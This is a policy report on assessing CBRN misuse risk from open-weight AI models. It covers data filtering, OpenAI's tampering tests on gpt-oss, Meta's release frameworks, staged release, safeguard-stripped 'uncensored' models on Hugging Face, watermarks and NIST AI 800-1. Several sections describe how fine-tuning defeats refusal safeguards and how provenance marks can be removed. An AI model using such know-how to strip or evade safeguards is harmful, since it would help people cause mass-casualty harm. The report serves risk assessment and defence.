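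AISI reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after studying open-weight protein models. Filtering reduced the targeted ability without doing much damage to others, but the effect did not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model. A developer who tested only the original version could therefore correctly report that the filter worked and still misjudge the risk of release.

Two things may explain why data filtering has lasted less well in biology models than in language models. Casper and colleagues observe that filtering has lasted better when researchers removed material on an entire field than when they removed a niche topic within one. The developer of a biology model can usually remove only a niche topic, because the model needs the rest of the field to be useful. Small models are also cheaper to retrain. The evidence covers few models, but for now an assessor should give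 less weight to data filtering in a specialised biology model than in a general language model, and should ask for tests of modified versions before accepting filtering as a reason to publish the weights.

### What an assessor needs on record

An assessor who arrives after training has to reconstruct these decisions from the developer's records. O'Brien and colleagues criticise developers for not saying precisely what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed and how they judged the result. Casper and colleagues also want to know how much computing power filtering used, and Tse and colleagues want capability forecasts and new tests after major changes. Meeting these requests would require the following records.

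| Record | What it helps the assessor judge |
|---|---|
| Purpose, planned tools and intended form of release | Whether the precautions would still work after release |
| Expected capability with and without safeguards | How far the developer is relying on refusals |
| What the filter was meant to remove, and how it worked | Whether it covered the relevant risks |
| Amount of data removed and computing power spent | How extensive the filtering was, compared with that of other developers |
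| Estimated errors and results of later tests | What the filter missed, what harmless text it removed, and whether it changed the model's abilities |
| Changes since the last assessment | Whether the earlier results still apply |

The effect of filtering training data is the hardest of these to establish. A low score on hazardous biology could reflect good filtering or a model that is weak at biology generally. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the model with a second one trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but training a second leading model would be extremely expensive. Developers could instead compare small pairs of models and extrapolate the difference to larger ones, though O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how the effects of filtering change with scale.

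Public reports contain much less than this. Among ten widely downloaded open-weight models that Casper and colleagues examined, six had documents that mentioned safety-related data curation, usually in a paragraph or less. Reflection AI's November 2026 account of its Beam model is a recent example. The company says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content and lists duplicate text, personal information and sexual material. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training. OpenAI is more specific about gpt-oss. It says it targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and it reports a comparison that reflects poorly on its filtering.

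### Why outsiders can rarely check

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, and outside researchers cannot extract a list of training documents from the weights. They can test what the model knows, but they cannot tell from a low score whether the model never learned the material or later training suppressed it. The difference matters because recovering suppressed knowledge is easier than teaching the model material it never learned.

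Publishing the data in full would be dangerous because the documents that a filter removed would form a ready-made collection of hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld their filtered data as a precaution, even though it contained only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A sensible compromise would be to let an independent auditor examine the records and samples of the data in confidence. The public would have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.

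Cryptography might eventually reduce the need to trust developers' accounts of how they trained a model. Researchers are developing "proof of training" methods, which would let a developer prove that it followed a particular training process, such as excluding a certain set of documents, without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that these methods require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. Current methods can also prove only simple claims, such as whether particular data was included. Even a proof that the developer had removed every document its filter flagged would not show that the filter had flagged the right ones.

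## What should be established before the weights are released?

A developer that finds a problem before release can retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards, offer it only as a hosted service or abandon it. After release, none of these steps would change the copies people have already downloaded, so publishing the weights is the last decision the developer fully controls. The tests done before release therefore have to cover what other people might do with the model for years afterwards.

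A model's size offers less protection than it once did, because even a very large model may no longer need a commercial data centre. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company's new 816-billion-parameter model can run on two desktop computers.

### Testing modified versions

Modified-model testing, also called tampering evaluation, means testing a model after changes that a downstream user could make. It can measure how much work it takes to defeat the model's safeguards, or how capable the model could become at something dangerous if a skilled person tried to improve it. Both matter because a model that is hard to alter may still be very dangerous once someone succeeds.

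Assessors still need to test the original version, since many people will use the model unmodified. But those results can be badly misleading on their own. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but it outscored human experts after OpenAI modified it.

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of modified versions. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. They worry that leaving out such tests encourages superficial safeguards, which do well on ordinary tests but fail once someone alters the model.

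Researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether a model's safeguards withstand modification. People can modify a model in countless ways, and testing them all would cost too much. Most research has looked only at fine-tuning, although other kinds of modification can also make a model less safe. A safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another, and researchers do not know which attacks would adequately represent the rest.

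Even when developers run such tests, the results are hard to compare because some researchers measure resistance in training steps and others in text, computing power or effort. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That expense would stop almost nobody, so a claim that a model withstood 5,000 steps means little until the developer converts it into money, time and skill and compares these with its threat actor profile.

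It also matters who tests a safeguard. Researchers who design tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other teams attacked safeguards added after the main phase of training, the most durable one that Casper and colleagues knew of withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Examples and steps are different units, but the contrast is still a good reason to have someone other than the designer attack a safeguard before anyone relies on it.

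A failed attempt to make a model dangerous provides only limited reassurance, as does an uplift trial that finds no effect. Someone may invent a better technique after release, and simple changes can sometimes raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. A developer can honestly report only how far a competent team got with a stated budget. If that result is close to the limit the developer considers tolerable, the developer should leave a margin for improvements that nobody has tried yet.

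### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In the summer of 2025 it postponed the release of a new open-weight model, citing safety concerns. Before the release, Özcan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's plan to test the model against its own safety framework might set a precedent for other open-weight developers. They also pointed out that the tests were voluntary and that nobody outside the company oversaw them.

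OpenAI's framework sets a threshold called High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold but was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached it.

Wallace and colleagues studied how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more capable someone could make it after release. They modified the larger of the two gpt-oss models to perform as well as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified version.

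The researchers compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get from a closed model by working around its safeguards. They compared the models' scores with those of human experts where they had them.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It matched or slightly beat the best other open-weight model on three tests. On the fourth, both the modified and original gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over all other open-weight models. On most of the tests, however, at least one other open-weight model already matched the original gpt-oss or came close. Even the modified gpt-oss did not reach the level of human experts on every test.

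OpenAI also worked with SecureBio to run four of SecureBio's tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in this part of the study.

OpenAI also had independent safety experts review the study, and it acted on some of their recommendations. This was sensible, but the experts' job was to improve the tests and how OpenAI reported them. The company itself decided what the results meant and whether to release the model.

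Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers modified gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. Their use of o3 without refusals had the opposite effect. The hosted service does refuse some requests, so gpt-oss might have added more to the help people could actually get from it than the scores suggest.

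### Similar to other models, but safe enough?

A model that scores about the same as other open-weight models has a low marginal risk, but its absolute risk could still be high, because all of them could be dangerous. A lead of three to five points is also small, but such leads add up when each new release raises the baseline for the next.

OpenAI did have a standard independent of other companies' models. The modified gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, and o3 was below High capability. But this argument depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, which is hard to confirm from written tests. Such tests measure only some of the skills a biological attack would require, so they could overstate or understate the danger. The High threshold for biology also concerns novices and known threats, so a model below it might still help a trained scientist.

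Wallace and colleagues describe their study as one contribution to a wider decision that also considers threat models and available safeguards, and they do not claim to have settled the absolute level of risk. They say OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to the risk a model would add, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. That same limit could justify giving more weight to the absolute level of risk instead, since a company that cannot correct a mistake has more reason to ask whether the danger is tolerable.

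A better defence of releasing gpt-oss is that withholding it would have denied attackers very little. That is a reason not to single out one developer, but it leaves the absolute risk unknown.

Later evidence is mildly reassuring about models from this period. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no statistically significant benefit from leading closed models, though it could not rule out a moderate one. But the results came out after OpenAI's decision, and the trial did not include people with scientific training or models modified for the purpose.

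### Meta's release rules

Meta has published the weights of many of its models and has written rules for deciding when to do so. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* introduced the first version of these rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would identify catastrophic outcomes, work out how different people might use AI to cause them, and set limits based on how much a model made this easier. It would also consider the model's benefits.

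Meta argued that openness improves risk assessment because outsiders can examine the models and report what they find. This is true for the field as a whole, but the findings come too late for the pre-release assessment of the model they concern, so Meta could use them only when it assessed its next model.

Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta's first framework contained no commitment to disclose the results of assessments made under it. They also noted that Meta had released the weights of Llama 4, its most advanced series of models at the time, without publishing an assessment against the framework.

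Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, goes much further. Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, open or closed, covering the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for the decision. It also promises to update a report promptly when circumstances materially change the assessment, and gives the move from closed to open release as an example. The framework adds the risk of losing control of AI to its areas of focus, but still omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

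The framework sorts models into three levels before Meta adds any safeguards.

| Level | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any of the listed threat scenarios | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Its release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release it only after validated safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
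| Critical | Further development could itself contribute to a threat scenario, or release could uniquely enable one in a way that Meta cannot prevent | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

The middle level matters most for open weights. No known safeguard reliably survives the changes users can make to the weights. Under a strict reading, the rule would therefore let Meta offer a high-risk model as a hosted service but make publishing its weights very hard to justify.

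Meta's chemical and biological scenarios include small groups with low or moderate skill as well as well-resourced experts, which is more informative than policies that describe a single kind of attacker or none. Meta also says it tries to measure the most a model could do, typically before adding safeguards, which avoids mistaking refusals for a lack of ability. But it plans these tests around the tools available "for the proposed deployment scenario", and people who download a model can give it any tools. For an open release, the test has to include the tools and fine-tuning that a capable user could add.

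Meta's baseline partly protects against a gradual rise in accepted risk. Its framework counts an outcome as catastrophic only if people could not bring it about using existing tools without general-purpose AI. An outcome therefore stays on the list even if earlier AI models already made it possible. Meta separately compares each new model with a group of similar ones, including other companies' models. Using both a fixed baseline and a current one works only if Meta does not treat a model's similarity to its competitors as an excuse for exceeding the fixed limit.

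Meta says it applies the same standards to its frontier models whether it releases them openly, through an API or in closed form. However, the company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision. Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate", but outsiders have no power to stop a release.

When Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, it said that the model had received additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that it had met the release thresholds in the company's Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The timing matters because anyone who finds a serious error in the full report will do so after people have downloaded the weights.

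Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder model closed for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). This is consistent with holding the strongest models to a stricter standard, though commercial reasons could lead to the same choice.

### Giving different people different access

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the evidence for a model's safety determines how open it can be. Most models could remain available to everyone, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, its developer could let only approved researchers download it. Medical research databases such as UK Biobank already work this way, sharing sensitive records only with vetted users who agree to protect them.

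Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they don't handle the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that a few models may eventually be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Leaking a patient's records mainly harms that patient, but if one approved researcher leaks a model's weights, the model becomes available to everyone and the vetting of the other researchers is wasted. A sandbox reduces this danger, but it may also prevent some of the research that people want the weights for. Developers would also have to keep paying for staff and computers, which they largely avoid when they publish the weights and users run the model themselves.

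The proposal also depends on thresholds that do not exist yet. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to set them, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and to document how testers should measure them. They suggest that a developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports each with evidence. This would be better than a general assurance that a model has passed its tests, and reviewers could also see which claims rely on safeguards that users can remove.

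Without common thresholds, one developer's caution may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's warning about its closed model Claude Opus 4 with the release of the updated DeepSeek R1, which was free to download and scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure the risk Anthropic was concerned about, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But nobody could tell from the companies' published results, because they shared no common test or threshold.

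### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer might first give the model to a small group of testers, then offer it through a public hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets the developer see unexpected uses and improve its safeguards while it can still change its plans.

The developer can also let people fine-tune the hosted model before release. It would normally block harmful training data, but Casper and colleagues suggest that at this stage it would want to see realistic attempts at misuse, since people will be able to make them anyway once the weights are public. This could reveal problems that the developer's own testers missed. But the people it most needs to learn about, those planning an attack, may stay away because the service records what customers do and they can wait for the download.

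Researchers are also developing technical methods that could offer more options between a hosted service and a free download. Casper and colleagues do not count any of these methods as true open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

- **Split deployment** puts part of the model on the user's computer and keeps the rest on the developer's server. The two have to exchange data repeatedly as a language model writes, which makes it slower. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part. This is easy when the hidden part is small, but researchers do not know how much harder it becomes with large models.
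- **Hardware locking** makes a model run only on approved, secure equipment. Smaller developers might be unable to afford it, and it would be difficult to set up across the many kinds of computer that people use for open-weight models.
- **Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to work with data that stays encrypted. A developer could publish an encrypted model and require users to send their inputs to it for encryption first. Existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Spark Open has roughly 10,000 times as many.

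For now, staged release of a leading model mostly means offering hosted access for a period and then publishing the weights. The hosted period can reveal accidents and common kinds of abuse, but it does not replace testing modified versions of the model, because customers can make only the changes the service allows.

The hosted period is also useful only if the developer is willing to change its release plans. Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within 12 days of making it available as a service, which left little time to investigate a problem and meant that any delay would break the promise. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights. A developer that has not decided whether to publish should test for open release from the beginning,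 or repeat the assessment before it decides. Calling the model open source would not remove all of the developer's legal duties in the European Union, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not extend to frontier models.

### What the developers of recent models have published

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that could guide malicious actors in developing and using CBRN weapons, and requires the development team to apply safeguards if a model crosses it. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published an evaluation of Amazon's closed model Nova 2.0 Lite under this framework, with CBRN as one of three high-risk areas.

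Amazon's launch announcement for its open-weight model Ergo emphasises speed, price and customers' freedom to adapt the model with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Its main table compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks of coding, science and professional work, none of which measures CBRN misuse. The scores show that Ergo is more capable than several earlier open-weight models, but not whether it crosses Amazon's CBRN limit. Knowing this matters more for Ergo than for Nova 2.0 Lite, because Amazon still controls Nova 2.0 Lite.

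Moonshot AI and Mistral AI, the developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, have made fewer public commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 12 developers with published safety policies, and neither company is among them. The list still uses the old name of Meta's framework, so it may also be missing newer policies from other companies. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for screening users' inputs but no tests of its models' capabilities. They also cited reports that Mistral had committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

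Outside testing has provided some evidence about Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an evaluation that focused on cybersecurity and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from increasingly capable open models. Reflection AI, a competitor, provided some evidence about biology by using Kimi K3 as the comparison in its small trial with novices. Neither assessed the CBRN risk of the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

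A published policy does not guarantee a published assessment, as the release of Llama 4 showed. A developer without a policy may have tested its model carefully and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a developer that did no tests. A developer can withhold dangerous details and still state which kinds of weapon it considered, which attackers it had in mind, whether it tested modified versions, what it compared them with and who checked the work. If it published this at the start of the hosted period, outside experts could look for mistakes while the developer could still keep the weights private.

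## How can the risk be assessed once copies spread and change?

Developers usually assess a model once, before release, but other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper computers, and connect it to search engines and other software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had altered at least twice in succession. Each change can undo something the original assessment relied on, and so can events that don't alter the model file.

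| Change after release | How it can make the original assessment out of date |
|---|---|
| Someone fine-tunes the model | Its safeguards may weaken, or it may learn what its developer left out |
| Someone merges it with another model | The result may combine abilities that nobody has tested together |
| Someone compresses it | More people can run it, and its safeguards may work less well |
| Someone connects it to new tools | Its earlier scores may understate what it can do |
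| Removing safeguards becomes easier | Attackers need less skill than the assessors assumed |
| Other models, laboratory services or defences improve | The baseline for marginal risk moves |

Some of these changes lower the risk. Better defences could make an old model less dangerous than it was at release, and equally capable newer models could make it less important.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

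Many people who weaken a model's safeguards do so unintentionally, and fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless data can be enough to weaken them, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). A company could screen its data for toxic material, find none, and still end up with a model that answers requests the original refused.

The next organisation to receive that model has to decide whether to deploy, reject or repair it, often without a full record of how the supplier trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a way to repair such models. To measure the damage first, the researchers assembled 14 small models from two families, including some fine-tuned for ordinary tasks and others deliberately made unsafe. They favoured models with public documentation, so the sample is less informative about poorly documented models, which are the hardest for a new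 user to judge.

Whether someone weakened a model's safeguards by accident or on purpose mainly affects what an assessor can do about it. A company that did so by mistake will probably welcome a warning and install a repair, but someone who removed the safeguards deliberately will ignore both. An attacker who finds the file can use it in either case, so an assessor can't disregard a model just because it was weakened by accident.

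### How many altered models are in circulation?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed recent count, identified 3,471 models that people had published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 after deliberately removing the safeguards. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Merged models and related datasets brought the total to 12,360 entries. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk Casper gave in November 2025, put the number of altered models at about 7,000. That figure probably included copies as well as originals, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

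About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that, as making them came to require much less technical knowledge. The number of people and groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. An assessment from early 2025 that assumed only a skilled attacker could remove a model's safeguards would have been badly out of date a year later.

10a Labs may have missed altered models whose makers did not disclose the change. It may also have counted some models more than once, because it counted entries on the site rather than distinct sets of weights.

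The total is a poor measure of CBRN risk. Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge that the model lacked, and 41% of the entries were fairly small models, with three to eight billion parameters. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models, 10a Labs classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could have been used for harmless or harmful ends. The number of altered models that are also highly capable in biology or chemistry would be more useful to an assessor, but the total does not show it.

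### What downloads, hosts and incident reports reveal

Download figures show how far a model has spread. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, which were downloaded more than 3 billion times in total from Hugging Face between November 2023 and March 2026. It also tracks models derived from them, using a label that names each model's parent. An assessor could use such figures to decide which models to re-examine first, since an overlooked danger would reach the most people through the most popular models.

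The figures do not show who downloaded a model or why. One download by a hosting company may serve thousands of customers, while copies that people pass on privately are not counted. The accuracy of the parent label depends on the person who filled it in.

It is even harder to see what happens inside companies. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee concluded that American businesses use them widely but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. To find out how Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere used the models, the committees requested documents and briefings from them, which few assessors could do. The committees' report is partly a case for American alternatives to Chinese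 models, but use is just as hard to track whichever country a model comes from.

Sites that distribute models can see more of what is circulating and can remove models that break their rules, but Casper and colleagues report that the sites struggle to identify such models reliably. Thousands of new models may arrive in a day, built in many different ways, and testing how each behaves after further modification would take a great deal of computing power.

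Removing copies also restricts access to a model less than it appears to. One account that had made 11% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. Copies of the same originals under other accounts or on other sites would not have been removed with it. 10a Labs concludes that a model's availability no longer depends on the person who first altered it.

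Hosts might still reduce some of the risk by making dangerous models less convenient to use. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and people who built applications mostly chose models that were easy to install. If hosts removed the copies that are easiest to install, someone with little skill or patience might give up. Removal would barely hinder a well-organised group, so its value depends on which threat actor the assessor is considering.

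Incident reports could show what people do with models after release. When an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, public reports identified the AI software involved and the DeepSeek model it ran on, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Cyberattacks happen often enough for assessors to learn from them, but CBRN attacks are too rare. If AI-assisted CBRN attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would still be about an 82% chance of seeing none in a given two-year period, so two years without one is very weak evidence that the models are safe.

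Reports of flaws that researchers find would be much more common than reports of attacks. But Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. This makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes that the developers themselves can no longer correct.

### Tracing where a model came from

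In the same talk, Casper said that someone would want to know what an unfamiliar model is, where it came from, who last changed it and what they did. Provenance methods are technical ways to answer these questions without relying on labels.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. Some watermarks appear in the text a model produces, for example as a slight preference for certain words that a statistical test can detect. An investigator could use such a mark to link a document to a particular model. But if separate software adds the mark as the model writes, anyone running the model can switch that software off. Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, although common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression can make existing text watermarks undetectable.

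Researchers are trying to make watermarks last longer. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that watermarked versions of a model with eight billion parameters scored within about two percentage points of the original on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, so the watermark had little effect on quality. Making the watermark last is harder, because a person planning an attack has good reason to try to remove it. Finding no watermark doesn't show that one was removed, since the model may never have had one.

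Tests of descent compare two models statistically to judge whether one descends from the other or the two were trained independently. They don't require the developer to have marked anything. If testers discovered a dangerous ability in a model only after copies had spread, they could use these tests to look for its descendants. They would still have to check each descendant's abilities, because it may have lost the dangerous one or gained others.

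Comparing two models takes little compute, but checking every pair among 10,000 models would take nearly 50 million comparisons. A test that wrongly links unrelated models 1% of the time would also produce about ten false parents for every 1,000 candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by testing a list of candidates in sequence and returning a set of likely parents with a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the set should contain the true parents about 19 times in 20, provided there is enough test data and the parents were on the original list.

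That method allows for several parents. Casper and colleagues found that most earlier methods assumed a single parent, although merged models are increasingly common. They also point to two unsolved problems: measuring each parent's contribution and dealing with people who deliberately disguise a model's origin. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, is also harder to trace because the new model may have a completely different structure.

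Proof of training is a cryptographic method that still requires far too much computation for large models. A proof for the original model also would not cover later changes. Everyone who altered the model would have to supply a new proof, and people with something to hide would be unlikely to do so.

Provenance methods are therefore most useful for finding careless users and accidental damage. In 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documents of ten widely downloaded models and found no mention of these methods, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

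### What became of NTIA's advice to monitor?

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to look for "leading indicators", measurements that give early warning of a risk. One of its examples was the abilities of the best closed models, because open models would probably develop similar ones within months or years. If a closed model began to give novices real help with biological weapons, the government would know roughly how long it had to prepare.

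That period has become much shorter. Stability AI, a developer of open models, told NTIA that open models once took about 28 months to approach a leading closed model, but that a more recent one took only eight. Another group estimated 18 months. Raschka calculates that the gap in general ability is now about three months. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for cybersecurity (quoted in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If biology follows a similar pattern, a warning sign in a closed model would leave little time to pass a law or prepare hospitals.

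Governments can gain time by testing closed models before their public release. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in July 2026, reports that CAISI has agreements with the major AI laboratories for such testing in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This testing is close to the early warning NTIA wanted, as long as the results reach the people who assess open models.

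There is little public sign that the government set up the broader monitoring programme NTIA had in mind, although CAISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. In June 2026 an executive order told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and to develop a classified way of measuring their advanced cyber capabilities. But *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the review and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

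If that report is right, the government has a process for the closed models that could give warning about American open releases, but no process for those releases themselves. The government also still seems to know little about where open models end up. In November 2026, more than two years after NTIA's report, the House committees grouped several of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

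### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Monitoring shows what has already happened to a model, while a pre-mortem starts from an imagined disaster and works back to the decisions that could have led to it. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments across the model lifecycle might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

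A major event here means terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Casper predicted that such an event would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The prediction covers a great many models, so it is informative mainly because it excludes closed models with good safeguards.

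Examining what distributors and governments do is valuable because a developer's own assessment rarely covers it. Suppose a developer publishes a model without testing modified versions, a website leaves a dangerous copy online after a complaint, and no regulator has required either of them to do more. All three could have reduced the risk, but an assessment of the original weights alone would have missed the later failures.

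A pre-mortem can't show how likely an attack is, because it starts by assuming one. Assuming a disaster can also make almost any earlier decision look like a mistake. Casper and his co-authors partly guard against this by making nine falsifiable predictions, so that others can check their reasoning if an attack takes place. Casper also hopes the work will speed up informed discussion after a first attack and so help prevent a second. The paper doesn't independently support the technical research on open-weight risks described above, because Casper led that research too.

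### What an assessor can still do

An assessor who discovers a serious danger after release can warn hosting companies, which can stop offering the model, and businesses, which can replace it or add filters around their own copies. The House committees note that replacing a model can take months, so an early warning is more useful than a complete one. A public warning is also risky, because attackers could learn from it which model to download. SecureBio left the weakest topic in its refusal tests unnamed for a similar reason. Warning hosts and health agencies in confidence first would reduce this risk, but would leave some ordinary users uninformed for longer.

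The assessor can also help the people responsible for defences against an attack. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises governments for trying to predict which AI risks are most likely and then preparing for those. It recommends building the ability to respond across many possible futures, on the grounds that defining this ability is feasible while comparing the risks accurately is not. This approach suits open-weight models well because, for example, a health agency can improve its detection of outbreaks without knowing which model an attacker might use, or whether the attacker will use one at all. A government with a limited budget still has to judge the risks to decide how much to spend on biological and chemical threats.

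Developers can use what they learn to change their next release. If people removed the last model's safeguards faster or more cheaply than its developer expected, the developer should assume next time that a less skilled attacker could do it. It might also offer the next model only as a hosted service, or leave a larger safety margin.

Governments have the same reason to concentrate on future releases. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at certain points. Hosted models are much easier to control. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. If the weights had been public,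 people would have kept using their copies.

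## How do the parts form one assessment, and who carries it out?

A threat actor profile, test results and a release decision are of little use separately. Someone has to use the profile to choose the tests, compare the results with a limit, and revise the conclusion when altered copies of the model appear. Several organisations have published frameworks that connect these steps. The frameworks look similar, but some of their steps stop working once the developer no longer controls the model.

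*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is one of the most detailed sets of guidelines. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that has since become CAISI. The guidelines are voluntary and address mainly the companies that first develop a model. They concern deliberate misuse, including for CBRN weapons, and cover models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Most specialised biology models are smaller, and the institute acknowledges that people can misuse small, specialised models too.

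### NIST AI 800-1, objective by objective

The guidelines have seven objectives. For each one, the institute suggests practices and lists the records that would show whether a developer had followed them.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use. It lists who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and how the model could help with each. It then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, compared with what people could do using existing tools.
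2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and what it will do if tests show that they are inadequate.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. The developer guards against theft of the weights, including by its own staff. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should not build it until it has dealt with the risk of theft.
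4. Measure the risk. Testers can start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They try to get the best performance out of the model, including by fine-tuning it, and allow for anything a real attacker could afford and they could not. When they attack the safeguards, they consider every level of access an attacker might have, including access to the weights.
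5. Mitigate the risk before deployment. The developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. The institute suggests a margin of safety, which should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The developer watches its own services, asks hosting sites to look for misuse, promises not to sue good-faith researchers, and pays rewards to people who report flaws.
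7. Disclose how it manages the risk. The developer publishes regular transparency reports, gives more detail to other developers and to companies that build on the model, and reports verified cases of misuse.

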